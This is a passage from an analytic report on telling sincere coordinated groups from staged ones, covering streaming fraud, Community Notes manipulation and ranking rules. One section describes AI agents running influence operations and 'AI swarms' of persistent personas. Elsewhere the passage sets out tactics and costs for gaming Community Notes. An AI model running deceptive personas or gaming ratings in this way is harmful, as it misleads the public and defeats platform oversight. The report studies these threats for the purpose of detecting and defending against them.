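| Using the platform in the same overall period | 84% |
| Each account's own period of activity | 81% |
| Each account's daily and weekly rhythm | 54% |
| The general rush to react to a post or link | 36% |

The last figure partly reflects the data, since many posts had only two users in the sample and so showed no general rush. Even so, the choice of model matters a great deal. When a song comes out at midnight, thousands of people who have never been in contact play it within minutes. They will look coordinated if the model ignores the release, but allowing for any rush may hide a campaign.

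Iannucci and colleagues recovered the known operations more accurately than earlier methods had. Their best median F1 score was 0.62, for reposts of the same post, compared with 0.39 for the best earlier method. The F1 score combines the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation with the share of the operation that the method finds, and a perfect score is 1. However, they gave their method the number of members in each operation, which a platform usually would not know. The simplest models of chance worked best, which suggests that these operations had made little effort to imitate ordinary users' timing. Platforms may have caught them for that reason, so more careful operations could be harder to find.

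The researchers also found that a tight cluster is weak evidence by itself. Using the model that allows for daily rhythms, they identified 51 cases in which the operation should have been undetectable. Their search still found a significantly dense cluster in 47 of them. Only 15 of the 51 cases had a cluster containing significantly more of the operation's accounts than a random selection would.

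Large groups are easier to detect than small ones. Iannucci and colleagues measure the strength of coordination, *μ*, as the average of −ln *p* − 1 across the group's pairs, where *p* is the probability that independent users would act so close together. Independent pairs average zero. For a group of *k* accounts among *n*, no method can reliably detect coordination if *μ* is below the smaller of these two values:

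√(2 ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1)) and √2 × *n* / *k*²

In a population of 100,000, the limit is about 0.10 for a group of 1,000 and 1.43 for a group of ten. Below the limit, any test's false-alarm rate and miss rate add up to at least 0.34. The formula is approximate and assumes that the pairs are independent. It implies that a fan club with thousands of members is much easier to find than a team of ten covert operators, who would have to act in far closer unison to stand out.

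### Finding a group and classifying it

Mannocci and colleagues treat detecting coordination and characterising it as separate tasks. Detection relies on actions, which are visible and hard to fake, while characterisation depends on participants' identities and intentions, which they can conceal. Cinelli and colleagues reviewed earlier research and found good results for detecting coordination but "only limited results" for distinguishing authentic from inauthentic coordination. Some researchers had avoided the problem by assuming that exceptionally strong coordination was always malicious.

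Later work has not removed the difficulty. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, used the same British data. They called the accounts coordinated but did not call them inauthentic, because the data could not show whether they were.

Elmas and colleagues found 11 coordinated groups, totalling 541 accounts, in 4.5 million tweets about the war. The largest group mainly retweeted accounts associated with Iran's Supreme Leader. Accounts in another group had all posted the same sentence calling for restraint, with a link to a campaign by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a US Quaker lobbying group. The committee had promoted the campaign openly on its website and Twitter account.

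The researchers could not tell from the tweets whether either group was staged. They wrote that showing state sponsorship of the first group would take more evidence. They suspected that bots had joined the Quaker campaign, because its accounts retweeted heavily and wrote almost nothing else of their own, but said this too needed further analysis.

The researchers read the 191 posts that the groups had amplified most and found 12 with misleading claims, all in three groups. A platform could use that result to decide which groups to investigate first. But it wouldn't show whether a group's coordination was sincere, since sincere people also share false claims and a hired crowd can share true ones.

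A search for coordinated retweeting can easily turn up more music fans than political campaigners. Axelrod and Paolillo (2025), in *Structure and Context of Retweet Coordination in the 2022 U.S. Midterm Elections*, studied tweets from 5 to 11 November, the week of the vote. They limited the data to users who had retweeted at least 20 posts and to posts that at least ten users had retweeted, which left 73,097 users and about 1.66 million retweets. They linked each user to the three others with the most similar retweets and measured how strongly each pair's choices were associated.

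An ordinary statistical significance test would have classed nearly everyone as coordinated. But the distribution of scores had two peaks, one for weaker links and a smaller one for stronger links. Axelrod and Paolillo set their threshold between the peaks, at about 0.67, and called anyone with a link above it a coordination candidate.

| Group of users | Users | Candidates | Share of the group |
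|---|---|---|---|
| Fans of BTS and other K-pop groups | 9,652 | 1,212 | 12.6% |
| Political right | 20,965 | 424 | 2.0% |
| Political left, mostly sharing Democratic messages | 12,764 | 381 | 3.0% |
| Political left, more partisan | 29,278 | 258 | 0.9% |

More than half of the 2,275 candidate accounts belonged to K-pop fans, although the dataset was about an election. Two music awards were taking votes on Twitter at the time, and fans openly asked each other for set numbers of retweets and replies. Many candidate accounts in the third group were also campaigning for Taylor Swift. Some urged people to "vote red", which referred to her album *Red* but could be mistaken for support for the Republicans.

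Axelrod and Paolillo explain that high similarity can arise from the bottom up, when motivated people settle on the same goal, or from the top down, when an organisation directs them. They still describe the K-pop candidates as coordinated actors trying to game the activity of ordinary fans. Their evidence for this is weak. The candidates may just have been the most devoted fans, since the paper also reports that they were doing much the same things as the others.

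### When other clues are available

Some records contain more than retweets. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.35 million videos that 362,000 users posted from August to October 2024, before the US presidential election. They looked for seven kinds of similarity, including identical sequences of hashtags, simultaneous posting, shared links, and repeated speech or video. For speech, they linked two accounts only if both had posted matching words at the same second at least twice.

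In August, the researchers used the hashtag method to find 68 accounts whose usernames all began with the same presidential candidate's name. Their videos carried the same watermark, and more than a third had synthetic voices. A different set of 68 accounts appeared in September, 21 of them with automatically generated usernames. Using other methods, the researchers found a network promoting a film about another candidate. TikTok accounts in that network had disappeared by the time they checked again, which somewhat supports their suspicions.

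Luceri's team used similarity scores to choose which accounts to examine, but their case that the accounts were inauthentic depended heavily on names, profile pictures, watermarks and voices. A music service that records only plays would have none of these clues. The team also had no independent list of fake accounts, so their study doesn't provide an error rate. They set strict thresholds to avoid accusing ordinary users, and accepted that they would miss some campaigns.

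Several signals were of little use. Duets, which play a user's video beside someone else's, and Stitches, which play it after a clip from someone else's, revealed no suspicious clusters, probably because people routinely use both to react to popular videos. Video replies did reveal a cluster, but its members were active partisans arguing with their opponents. The researchers judged them organic because they didn't post in unison or repeat the same messages. Fans who all stream a song at eight o'clock act in unison and repeat the same action, so the same reasoning could count against them.

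### Warning signs in streaming data

Music companies face this problem when they look for artificial streams. IMPALA's *Streaming Manipulation Guidance for Members* (2026) lists warning signs for the independent European labels that the association represents. Many of these signs also describe devoted fans:

| Warning sign | How fraud can cause it | How fans can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated looping | A script replays the song | Fans replay it to raise the total |
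| Many streams per listener | An operator has few accounts and uses them heavily | A small fan club listens constantly |
| A sudden spike, then a fall | A service finds and removes the accounts | Fans stop when the chart week ends |
| Few skips and uniform full-length plays | A script plays each track to the end | Fans let the song finish so that it counts |
| Streams from unexpected countries | An operator rents accounts abroad | Fans abroad join the campaign |

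Other signs are harder to attribute to fans. Real fans usually follow the singer and talk about the music, so high streaming figures with no growth in the audience are more suspicious. Streams that all come from one playlist with hardly any followers are also more suspicious. IMPALA describes a playlist whose plays stayed near zero for months, rose quickly to about 1,200 and fell back to zero. Nearly all the listeners to one song on it were men using phones.

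IMPALA advises its members to consider several signs together, because "no single indicator is enough to confirm manipulation". Doing so should help distinguish crude bots from a fan club. It will help less if a promoter pays real listeners who already follow similar singers, since their accounts have ordinary histories and their plays come from many places.

Even when a service identifies fake plays, it may not know who ordered them. IMPALA distinguishes criminals who run the schemes, labels that unwittingly buy artificial streams from a marketing company, and uninvolved musicians. Fraudsters add legitimate songs to their playlists to make the activity look normal. Since April 2024 Spotify has charged labels and distributors €10 a month for each track with significant artificial streaming, so the penalty can fall on a victim. IMPALA supports such penalties only with safeguards against mistakes,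 and tells labels to keep records of their promotions in case they need to appeal.

### A limit on every test

There is a mathematical limit to what better software can achieve. Suppose sincere groups produce a record *x* with probability *P*(*x*), and staged groups produce it with probability *Q*(*x*). A test flags some records and passes the rest. Its true-positive rate is the share of staged groups it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of sincere groups it flags. For any test,

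true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ ½ × sum of |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two kinds of record. It is 0 if sincere and staged groups produce every record equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same record. The best possible test flags exactly the records that are more common among staged groups. Flagging any other record adds at least as many percentage points to the false-positive rate as to the true-positive rate.

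For example, suppose a streaming service sorts campaigns by how much looping they involve:

| Amount of looping | Sincere groups | Staged groups |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 40% |
| Medium | 30% | 35% |
| High | 10% | 25% |

The distance is ½ × (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 0.20. If the service flags groups with medium or high looping, it flags 60% of staged groups and 40% of sincere ones, a difference of 20 percentage points. If it flags only groups with high looping, it flags 25% of staged groups and 10% of sincere ones, a difference of 15 points. No formula based on this table can produce a difference greater than 20 points.

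If the fans and the paid participants in the song example produce the same records with the same probabilities, the distance is zero and every test flags both groups equally often. A ranking objective has the same limitation because it calculates scores from the records, so identical records receive the same score however complicated the calculation is. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help, because the two groups would still match.

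In practice, the records of fans and paid participants are rarely identical. Fans have probably played the singer's earlier songs, while some paid participants may never have heard of the singer. Adding listening histories to the record could therefore make a test much more accurate. A promoter could respond by recruiting existing fans or asking people to play the older songs first, which would cost more but reduce the difference again. The limit on a test's accuracy therefore depends on what the service records and how much effort the promoter makes.

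Iannucci and colleagues calculated a similar limit, a floor on the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates. If that sum is at least 0.34, the true-positive rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most 0.66. But their calculation concerns whether a coordinated group is present. Nobody has a comparable estimate for telling sincere groups from staged ones, since that would require a representative sample of both, including staged campaigns that nobody has caught.

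### False alarms when deception is rare

Even an accurate test can be wrong about most of the groups it flags. Suppose 2% of a platform's 10,000 coordinated groups are deceptive, and its test detects 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others. The test would flag 180 deceptive groups and 490 that are not deceptive.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 200 deceptive groups | 180 | 20 |
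| 9,800 honest groups | 490 | 9,310 |

In this invented example, the platform makes 180 correct accusations and 490 false ones, so only 27% of the flagged groups are deceptive. The test is still very good. Its true-positive rate exceeds its false-positive rate by 85 percentage points, which is possible only if the records of sincere and staged coordination are at least 0.85 apart in total variation distance.

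The result depends heavily on how common deception is. If 20% of the groups were deceptive, the same test would produce 1,800 correct flags and 400 wrong ones, so 82% of its flags would be correct. With deception at 2%, the platform would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 1.8% for even half of the flags to be correct.

The test may still be useful for deciding whom to investigate. It narrows 10,000 groups to 670 and raises the share of deceptive groups from 2% to 27%. Suppose investigators then look for evidence of hidden payments in those 670 groups, and this second check confirms 80% of the deceptive groups and wrongly implicates 1% of the honest ones. If the errors of the two checks are independent, the platform correctly accuses 144 groups and wrongly accuses about five. If it acts on the first test alone, most of the groups it punishes will be honest.

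### Evidence from outside the record

Payments, instructions, disclosure and account ownership can distinguish campaigns whose plays or likes look identical. Different people have access to each kind of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can establish | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Whether a sponsor rewarded people for taking part | Participants, promoters, banks, tax officials and courts |
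| Instructions | Who planned the campaign, and whether they asked people to hide it | Members, journalists who join, and investigators with legal powers |
| Disclosure | Whether participants told their audience about the sponsor | Anyone who can see the posts |
| Account ownership | Whether each account belongs to a separate person | Mainly the platform, through logins, devices and identity checks |

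Indicator's *Crying girls will make you rich* describes companies that pay creators to open new accounts and post hundreds or thousands of videos that look like ordinary people's. The creators are real, and an enthusiastic customer could have made any of the videos. The US Federal Trade Commission requires creators to disclose a paid relationship in the post. A missing disclosure is easy to see, but it breaks that rule only if there was a paid relationship, and viewers may not be able to tell that from the video.

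Investigators sometimes find evidence where a platform would not think to look. According to *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, an online overview of recent research, one group of researchers used employees' CVs to reconstruct the workings of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that interfered in the 2016 US election. In the Korean chart-rigging and Romanian election cases, prosecutors and tax officials supplied evidence that the streaming and social media data had not shown.

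Researchers can also buy fake engagement, so they know which activity is false. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that advises NATO on communications, did this on several social networks. X and YouTube removed the largest proportion of its purchases, while Facebook, Instagram and TikTok left most of them in place. In a separate test on advertisements, €252 bought 206,234 views, 200 likes and 17,442 fake comments. These results suggest that platforms miss a lot of fairly crude manipulation and might catch it without settling the harder cases. IMPALA reports a more encouraging test, in which Spotify identified and removed the artificial streams that an IMPALA member had bought.

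IMPALA wants streaming services to adopt stronger "know your customer" checks, like those banks use, for accounts that upload or earn money from music on a large scale. These checks would help identify repeat offenders and the people who receive the money, but they wouldn't reveal whether someone had paid a particular listener to play a track, and listeners far outnumber uploaders.

None of this evidence directly shows whether people are sincere. A person may accept $5 to stream a song they already love, and an unpaid activist may share it without listening. Evidence of secret payment does show that somebody hid a sponsor, which is enough to enforce a rule against deception. A platform that wants to count only plays by people who enjoy the song would need other evidence.

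Collecting the evidence can also harm honest groups. To find secret instructions, a platform or government might have to read activists' private messages. Luceri and colleagues warn that tools for finding coordination could mislabel legitimate activism or help authorities suppress dissent. A fan club may be happy to publish its streaming guide, but protesters under an authoritarian government have good reason to keep their plans and identities secret.

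### AI-run personas

AI makes it easier to invent participants who look different from each other. The research overview describes a 2025 simulation in which AI agents ran an influence operation. When the agents only knew who their teammates were, they produced almost the same patterns of coordination as when they discussed strategy together. They posted in unison, told similar stories and amplified each other's posts. Di Marco and colleagues also cite evidence that autonomous agents can reproduce the patterns of real campaigns without direct human control.

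These agents did not escape methods that detect coordination, because they produced the patterns those methods look for. But people who recognise each other as allies also post together and share each other's messages, so a platform that finds a cluster may not be able to tell whether it is sincere or staged. The platform can't rely on finding traces of a central plan either, because the agents didn't need one.

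Actual campaigns have often been less sophisticated. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) describes at least 25 accounts that urged people to join 25 March protests that never took place. Most of the accounts had identical or nearly identical profile pictures. The accounts in Luceri's study used synthetic voices but had matching names. In both cases, AI made the videos cheaper to produce, but the operators did not make the accounts look independent.

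Operators may not stay this careless. The overview describes a 2026 paper by Schroeder and colleagues on "AI swarms", networks of agents that keep their identities over time, adapt to their audience and work across several platforms. The paper describes a threat but does not measure how common such swarms are. If operators build them, investigators will find fewer copied profiles and repeated scripts, and will have more reason to ask whether each account belongs to a real person.

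### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood lets someone show that they are a unique human, ideally without revealing their name. A system might check identity documents, scan eyes or rely on in-person meetings, and then give each person one credential. If a platform accepted one account per credential, an operator could no longer invent 1,000 listeners by registering 1,000 accounts. This would remove much of the advantage of AI personas, and rules that count each listener once would become more reliable.

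The credential would do little to classify groups of real people. In the song example, the fans, the activists and the paid participants would all pass, as the Hugo slate voters would have. It does not show why people played the song or who asked them to.

A credential doesn't prove that its owner is using the account. Somebody could verify an account and then rent it to a promoter or let an AI agent run it. Repeated checks would make this harder but would burden ordinary users. People without suitable documents might lose access, and dissidents might not trust a promise to keep their identities secret.

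The main benefit would be to make staged support more expensive. A promoter who wanted 1,000 votes would have to find and pay 1,000 people, or rent their credentials. Each of them could tell a journalist about the arrangement, which would give investigators a better chance of finding evidence that isn't in the play records.

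## Whether these counting rules withstand organised groups, and whom they disadvantage

Even if every account belonged to a different person, a group could still study a counting rule and vote in whatever way suited it. Under bridging, a group can make its support appear to come from opposing camps, or withhold the support that other people's items need. Most of the evidence concerns Community Notes, because X publishes the programme's ratings and code, so outsiders can rerun the scoring.

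### False agreement

Because Community Notes infers viewpoints from past ratings, it can't distinguish someone who holds a view from someone who has rated as though they held it. If some members of a group first build a rating history typical of the opposing side, the formula will treat the group's later support for a note as agreement between opponents.

*Gaming Consensus*, a joint study by Stanford researchers and X staff, measured how easily a group could do this. In a simulation based on real ratings up to January 2025, 100 accounts each rated 100 existing notes and ended up spread across most of the range of viewpoints. The study then calculated how many extra ratings from such accounts would push recent notes over the publication threshold.

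| Notes, by score before the extra ratings | Share that fewer than ten ratings could push over the threshold |
|---|---|
| Below −0.05 (not helpful) | 0% |
| Lowest quarter | 0.5% to 1.0% |
| Lower half | 7.0% to 10.7% |
| All notes below the 0.40 threshold | 27.2% to 31.6% |

The higher figures assume that the accounts can imitate even the most extreme real raters. The accounts could not get notes published that raters had firmly rejected, so a small group would find it much easier to publish a mediocre note than a terrible one. The study also found that a "Not Helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score, which is a flaw.

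The study estimates that ten such ratings would cost about $30.50. X requires a verified phone number, so each account needs phone service at $3 a month, and each rating takes ten seconds, worth 5 cents at California's minimum wage. The estimate leaves out the time spent building a record. A hundred earlier ratings at ten seconds each would take each person about 17 minutes, adding roughly $47 for ten people.

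Fans or activists who already have phones and established accounts would need almost nothing more to take part. An operator using fake accounts has to obtain phone numbers and wait until the accounts are six months old before they can rate. But some of the real people would have to rate against their own opinions for a while, which isn't a problem for fake accounts. The operator can also use the same accounts on many notes, although X is more likely to notice accounts that repeatedly rate together.

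A rule against fake accounts would not cover volunteers who deceive the system by misrepresenting their opinions. The politically mixed fandom described earlier would not need to misrepresent its opinions to influence the ranking.

These estimates apply to the core formula, but X has added other checks. It looks for people who rate together, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "Helpful" ratings from each side of the political line. The last check does little against a group that has placed members on both sides. But if the group gets a note published, the note becomes visible and attracts more raters, who may vote it down.

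In response to the study, X began calculating a separate score from the ratings of contributors it had asked to rate a note. If that score differs too much from the overall one, X does not publish the note. If X asked a random 1% of raters, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of ratings into the sample, which would raise the cost to about $3,000.

This is probably the most useful safeguard, because it limits a group's ability to choose where it votes. It works on real people as well as fake ones, but it depends on enough invited contributors responding.

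### Either side's veto

Bridging makes promotion harder by requiring support from both camps, but this also lets either camp block it. In the earlier example, Note B was published with 60 "Helpful" ratings from each side. Suppose 40 more people from one camp rate it "Not Helpful". Approval in that camp falls to 60%, and the note's score drops from about 0.60 to about 0.40. One or two more objections would hide it. Extra support from the other camp can't compensate, since the score would be the same if that camp had supplied 6,000 "Helpful" ratings instead of 60.

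The formula is doing what its designers intended if those 40 people sincerely find the note misleading, but an organiser may have sent them.

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated organised blocking with X's open-source code. They invented 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, so they knew which notes deserved publication. Some raters voted down every helpful note that leaned one way politically and rated everything else honestly.

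When these saboteurs made up about 5% of raters, the algorithm began to miss more of the helpful notes they targeted. At about 20%, it published none of them, while notes that leaned the other way fared as well as before. The share of saboteurs needed to block 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate.

Keeping every helpful note from appearing took even fewer people. Saboteurs who made up about 12% of raters did it by voting down helpful notes of every kind, without coordinating. X's filter for unreliable raters failed to remove them because their votes had already changed the results so much that they looked reliable.

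The simulated notes had an average of about 92 ratings each, so 20% of raters comes to around 18 people per note. A real group could concentrate on the notes it cared about, so it wouldn't need to include a fifth of the more than one million people who have rated notes on X. The simulation mainly tests the core formula and the filter, so X's other safeguards might raise the number needed per note.

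The simulation is good evidence that saboteurs can block notes. They had almost no effect on how many unhelpful notes the algorithm published, but they never tried to promote any, so the simulation doesn't show that promotion would fail.

An organised group appears to have blocked notes in at least one case. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election to remove notes from 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservatives. They voted down 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets. They also posted notes of their own, sometimes in identical words, stating that no correction was needed.

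The tweets lost more of their visible notes than usual. Indicator could not establish who ran the five accounts, and acknowledged that the accounts' objections were sometimes right. Ordinary Conservative supporters may also have voted the notes down, so the effect of the five accounts is uncertain.

Many notes disappear without any known campaign. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and found that X later withdrew 30.2% of them. Notes about health and politics and notes on posts by people with many followers were more likely to disappear.

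Publication seems to provoke opposition. The number of ratings rose by 17% for notes that stayed up and by almost 90% for notes that later disappeared. People who usually agreed with a note's writer became more supportive, and people who usually disagreed became more hostile. These usual opponents supplied only about 8% of the ratings in the four hours before and after publication, but when Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without their ratings, the notes that had disappeared gained the most.

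They conclude that polarised or strategic rating explains the losses better than poor notes do. The rerun is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because leaving out a note's opponents will usually raise its score whether or not their objections were fair. The opponents also turned especially against notes that cited high-quality sources, which is stronger evidence. But the data can't distinguish organised blocking from ordinary partisans seeing a note and disliking it.

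A few very active people also have a large influence, with or without coordination. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that 20% of raters supply about 80% of the ratings, and that the most active tenth are the most politically one-sided. When they removed the ten most active raters and reran X's code, 4,587 of 152,565 published notes (3%) no longer qualified.

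That test shows how much the results depend on ten people, not that the ten did anything wrong. X's recalculation without the most active 0.1% of raters partly addresses this, and Nudo and colleagues suggest limiting how much one person's activity counts. X also makes published notes slightly harder to remove. In some cases a note stays up until its score falls below 0.39, and after two weeks X normally stops changing a note's status.

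### How many notes appear, and how late

By January 2025 contributors had written 1.85 million notes. According to *Gaming Consensus*, X was displaying 7.9% of them, had classed 4.0% as not helpful and had left 88.1% waiting for more ratings. Truong and colleagues cite a displayed share of 13.1% for March 2024, 8.2% for May 2025 and about 6% for Meta's version of the programme. In the data Chuai and colleagues used, 10% of notes appeared at some point and only 7% stayed up.

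A low rate isn't necessarily a failure, because contributors also propose poor notes, duplicates and notes on posts that need no correction. But in the simulation by Truong and colleagues, the algorithm failed to publish 30% to 40% of the helpful notes even when all raters were honest and none were polarised. In a smaller simulation where all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, it missed only 1.3%. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from a shortage of ratings, which also makes it easier for a small group to affect a note.

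Notes that do appear are often late. The non-profit research group ISD reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), its submission to the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite earlier research in which notes roughly halved a post's reposts if they appeared within 12 hours, but reduced them by less than 10% after about 48 hours. A group may therefore achieve most of what it wanted just by delaying a note. X's safeguards can also weaken a note's effect when they hold it back to collect more ratings.

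Political notes are especially unlikely to be displayed. *Fact-check?* (2026), a study of how people seek and receive corrections, gives the share of posts with notes by topic. The last column below divides its figures for displayed notes by those for all proposed notes.

| Topic | Posts with any proposed note | Posts with a displayed note | Displayed as a share of proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and government | 20.2% | 2.7% | 13% |
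| Sports | 11.3% | 1.9% | 17% |
| War and geopolitics | 15.5% | 3.0% | 19% |
| Health and medicine | 21.7% | 4.7% | 22% |
| Entertainment and culture | 15.2% | 4.1% | 27% |
| Technology and AI | 15.2% | 5.1% | 34% |

Among posts that the study judged inaccurate, 5.5% of political posts had a displayed note, compared with 10.0% of technology posts. Contributors had proposed plenty of notes on political posts, so the shortage of displayed notes arose after the proposal stage. This fits Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors*, which describes notes on divisive subjects remaining undecided because raters with different opinions cannot agree. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) also reports that raters split along ideological lines much more over political posts than over others.

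Sports has the second-lowest share, although that figure is based on only about 21 posts with displayed notes. Rivalry between fans may partly explain the low share, or too few people may have rated the notes.

### Raters who hold minority views

In September 2022 Twitter introduced a score called Rating Impact, which rises when someone's rating matches a note's final status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need a certain score before they can write notes, so people with unusual opinions have a reason to guess what the majority will decide.

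Alimohammadi and colleagues compared the months before and after the change. The share of raters on the smaller political side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that side's average position moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods, the correlation between how well a note matched their estimated views and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters' share.

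Controversial subjects also gained less from the programme's growth. Before the change, about 6% of first notes on posts were eventually rated helpful, whether or not the subject was controversial. Afterwards, 12.6% were rated helpful on controversial subjects and 19.9% on other subjects.

The researchers interpret all this as strategic conformity. The timing fits, but around then Twitter was also opening the programme to the wider public and relaxing its definition of helpfulness, so the new score may not have caused all of it. If it did, the fault lies in how X audits its raters, because a platform could use the bridging formula without rewarding people for matching the result.

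*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* interprets a similar pattern more favourably. It compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after Twitter replaced majority voting with bridging, and found that the estimated positions of both had become less polarised. Contributors may have learned to write and reward notes that their opponents could accept, as bridging is meant to encourage, or people with unpopular views may have learned to hide them. Both studies estimate viewpoints from ratings, which would look less polarised in either case. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by privately asking raters what they thought of the same notes.

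Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters who are consistent, given their estimated viewpoint, so that consistent raters who disagree with the majority would keep their influence. In a test on ratings from 2023 and 2024, this reduced the median error in predicting the following week's ratings by 28%, and the average error by about 6%. But people who follow an organiser's instructions can also be very consistent, so the change might strengthen a disciplined campaign as well as a sincere minority.

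### Movements that begin in one group

Critics argue that bridging favours the existing middle over groups whose first supporters have a lot in common, such as new protest movements, minority-language communities and niche fandoms. For example, a simple version of the rule ranks a post by its lowest approval rate in any group. If 90% of one side and 10% of the other approve of a protest post, it scores 10%. It then ranks below a bland post that 30% of each side likes, although the protest post has far more supporters in total.

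*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the objection to bridging with fans of two rival basketball teams, the Boston Celtics and the New York Knicks. The only posts that appeal to both groups might be about Kadeem Allen, who played for each team. A bridging feed would then be full of posts about him, with little for fans who wanted to read about their own team.

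Minority-language speakers may be at a more basic disadvantage because hardly anyone outside their community can read their posts well enough to approve of them. The ranking of those posts then depends on what the system assumes about people who haven't voted, and Polis and Community Notes treat these people differently.

The usual alternative is ranking by engagement, which also disadvantages small groups. Revel and colleagues compared the two rules using comments about campus protests from two online sessions of about 300 Americans each. They used each rule to select eight comments for each of ten questions, then counted the participants who approved of none of the eight. They then repeated the selection with a guarantee called justified representation. With eight places, this means that if at least an eighth of the participants all approve of the same comment, at least one of those participants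 must approve of a selected comment.

| Rule for choosing comments | Participants left out, without the guarantee | Participants left out, with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Most approvals (engagement) | 18% | 5% |
| Highest minimum approval across political groups (bridging) | 15% | 4% |

Bridging alone left out slightly fewer people than engagement did, but the guarantee made a much larger difference. Without the guarantee, the bridging score of the selected comments would have been only about 6% higher. This supports the reply that bridging can be one of several signals that decide what people see.

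*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) reached a similar conclusion. On controversial questions, engagement ranking represented participants no better than a random selection. Bridging consistently did better, but usually not as well as rules with a representation guarantee. The two studies are not independent, because both relied mainly on the same American dataset, in which software had inferred many of the votes. But Hafid and colleagues found much the same pattern in data from a virtual UK citizens' assembly.

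The guarantee offers little to a movement that has just begun. A group with 2% of the participants would have no claim unless the platform selected at least 50 comments.

The guarantee also protects organised groups. If 1,000 activists among 8,000 readers all back the same comment, they count as a group that deserves representation, even if a promoter is paying them. The guarantee would not entitle them to all eight places, much as E Pluribus Hugo usually leaves a slate with only some of the finalists. But a platform that sets places aside for items with support from one group cannot limit those places to sincere groups, so making more room for new movements also makes more room for campaigns that resemble them.

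### An experiment on new topics and organised groups

Both Revel and colleagues and Hafid and colleagues call for tests on live platforms, because people may behave differently once a new ranking affects what they see. One trial could examine both the counting rules' bias against new movements and their resistance to organised groups.

A platform could test the critics' claim that bridging is biased by reserving some places in its feed for each of three rules: engagement, bridging, and bridging with a representation guarantee. It would assign new topics to the rules at random and record how many reached people outside the group where they began. It would also show every topic, including those that failed to spread, to a random sample of outsiders and ask whether each was worth seeing. If bridging held back more of the topics that outsiders valued than engagement ranking did, the critics would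 be right.

The trial would need to be fairly large. Suppose 10% of new topics spread beyond their original supporters under engagement ranking and 5% did under bridging. The platform would need about 430 topics under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

To test whether a counting rule withstands organised groups, researchers could recruit groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 volunteers and ask them to promote or block harmless posts chosen at random. They would compare these posts with similar ones that nobody had targeted, without telling the platform's detection staff which were which. The test should use real people with their own accounts, because a simulation can't show how many fans would spend weeks rating against their own opinions to help a song.

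## How well ranking targets capture what people want

Whether an organised group has manipulated a feed depends on what the ranking is for. A trial with volunteers could show whether such a group can move a post up the feed, but not whether doing so is manipulation.

### Three purposes

A ranking can predict what one user will enjoy, report what the public likes, or show people what deserves their attention. Suppose 1,000 residents of a valley campaign for a song about their polluted river by playing and sharing it. The campaign is almost no help to a recommender choosing the next track for a jazz listener abroad. It distorts a chart of national taste by making the song look more popular than it is. But it is useful information for a page meant to highlight things worth knowing about, because 1,000 people cared enough about the river to organise.

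A recording of rain that two million people play to fall asleep is the opposite case. It belongs near the top of a popularity chart and may be a good recommendation for a poor sleeper, but nobody needs a front page to draw attention to it.

How much a hidden payment matters also depends on the ranking's purpose. It does not make a recommender less accurate if other listeners enjoy the song. On the page about things worth knowing, it removes most of the information, because people made the effort for money and not out of concern. Deceiving listeners may be wrong in either case, but that is a separate objection from inaccuracy.

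Platforms seldom commit to one purpose, and their broad goals are hard to rank by. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that a goal such as keeping users entertained doesn't help decide which post to show one person at one moment. Engineers therefore rank by something they can predict, such as a like or a long view, and organised users can target those signals.

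### Two songs, three counts

Song A has 1,000 fans who each play it 50 times in a week. Song B has 20,000 listeners who each play it twice.

| Counting rule | Song A | Song B | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plays | 50,000 | 40,000 | A |
| Different listeners | 1,000 | 20,000 | B |
| Plays, with a cap of ten per person | 10,000 | 40,000 | B |

All three counts are accurate, but they give different weight to intensity (how much each person wants the song) and breadth (how many people want it). A count of plays includes every repeat play, while a count of listeners includes each person only once.

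A cap is a compromise, and in this example any cap below 40 plays puts B first. A smoother compromise raises each person's plays to a power *p* between 0 and 1 before adding them up. With *p* = 1 the result is total plays, and with *p* = 0 it is the number of listeners. At *p* = ½, the square root used in quadratic funding, A scores about 7,100 and B about 28,300. Song A ranks first only if *p* is above about 0.93, so giving repeat plays even slightly less weight puts B first. Listening data can't determine the right value of *p*, because choosing it means deciding how much one person's enthusiasm should count against other people's milder liking.

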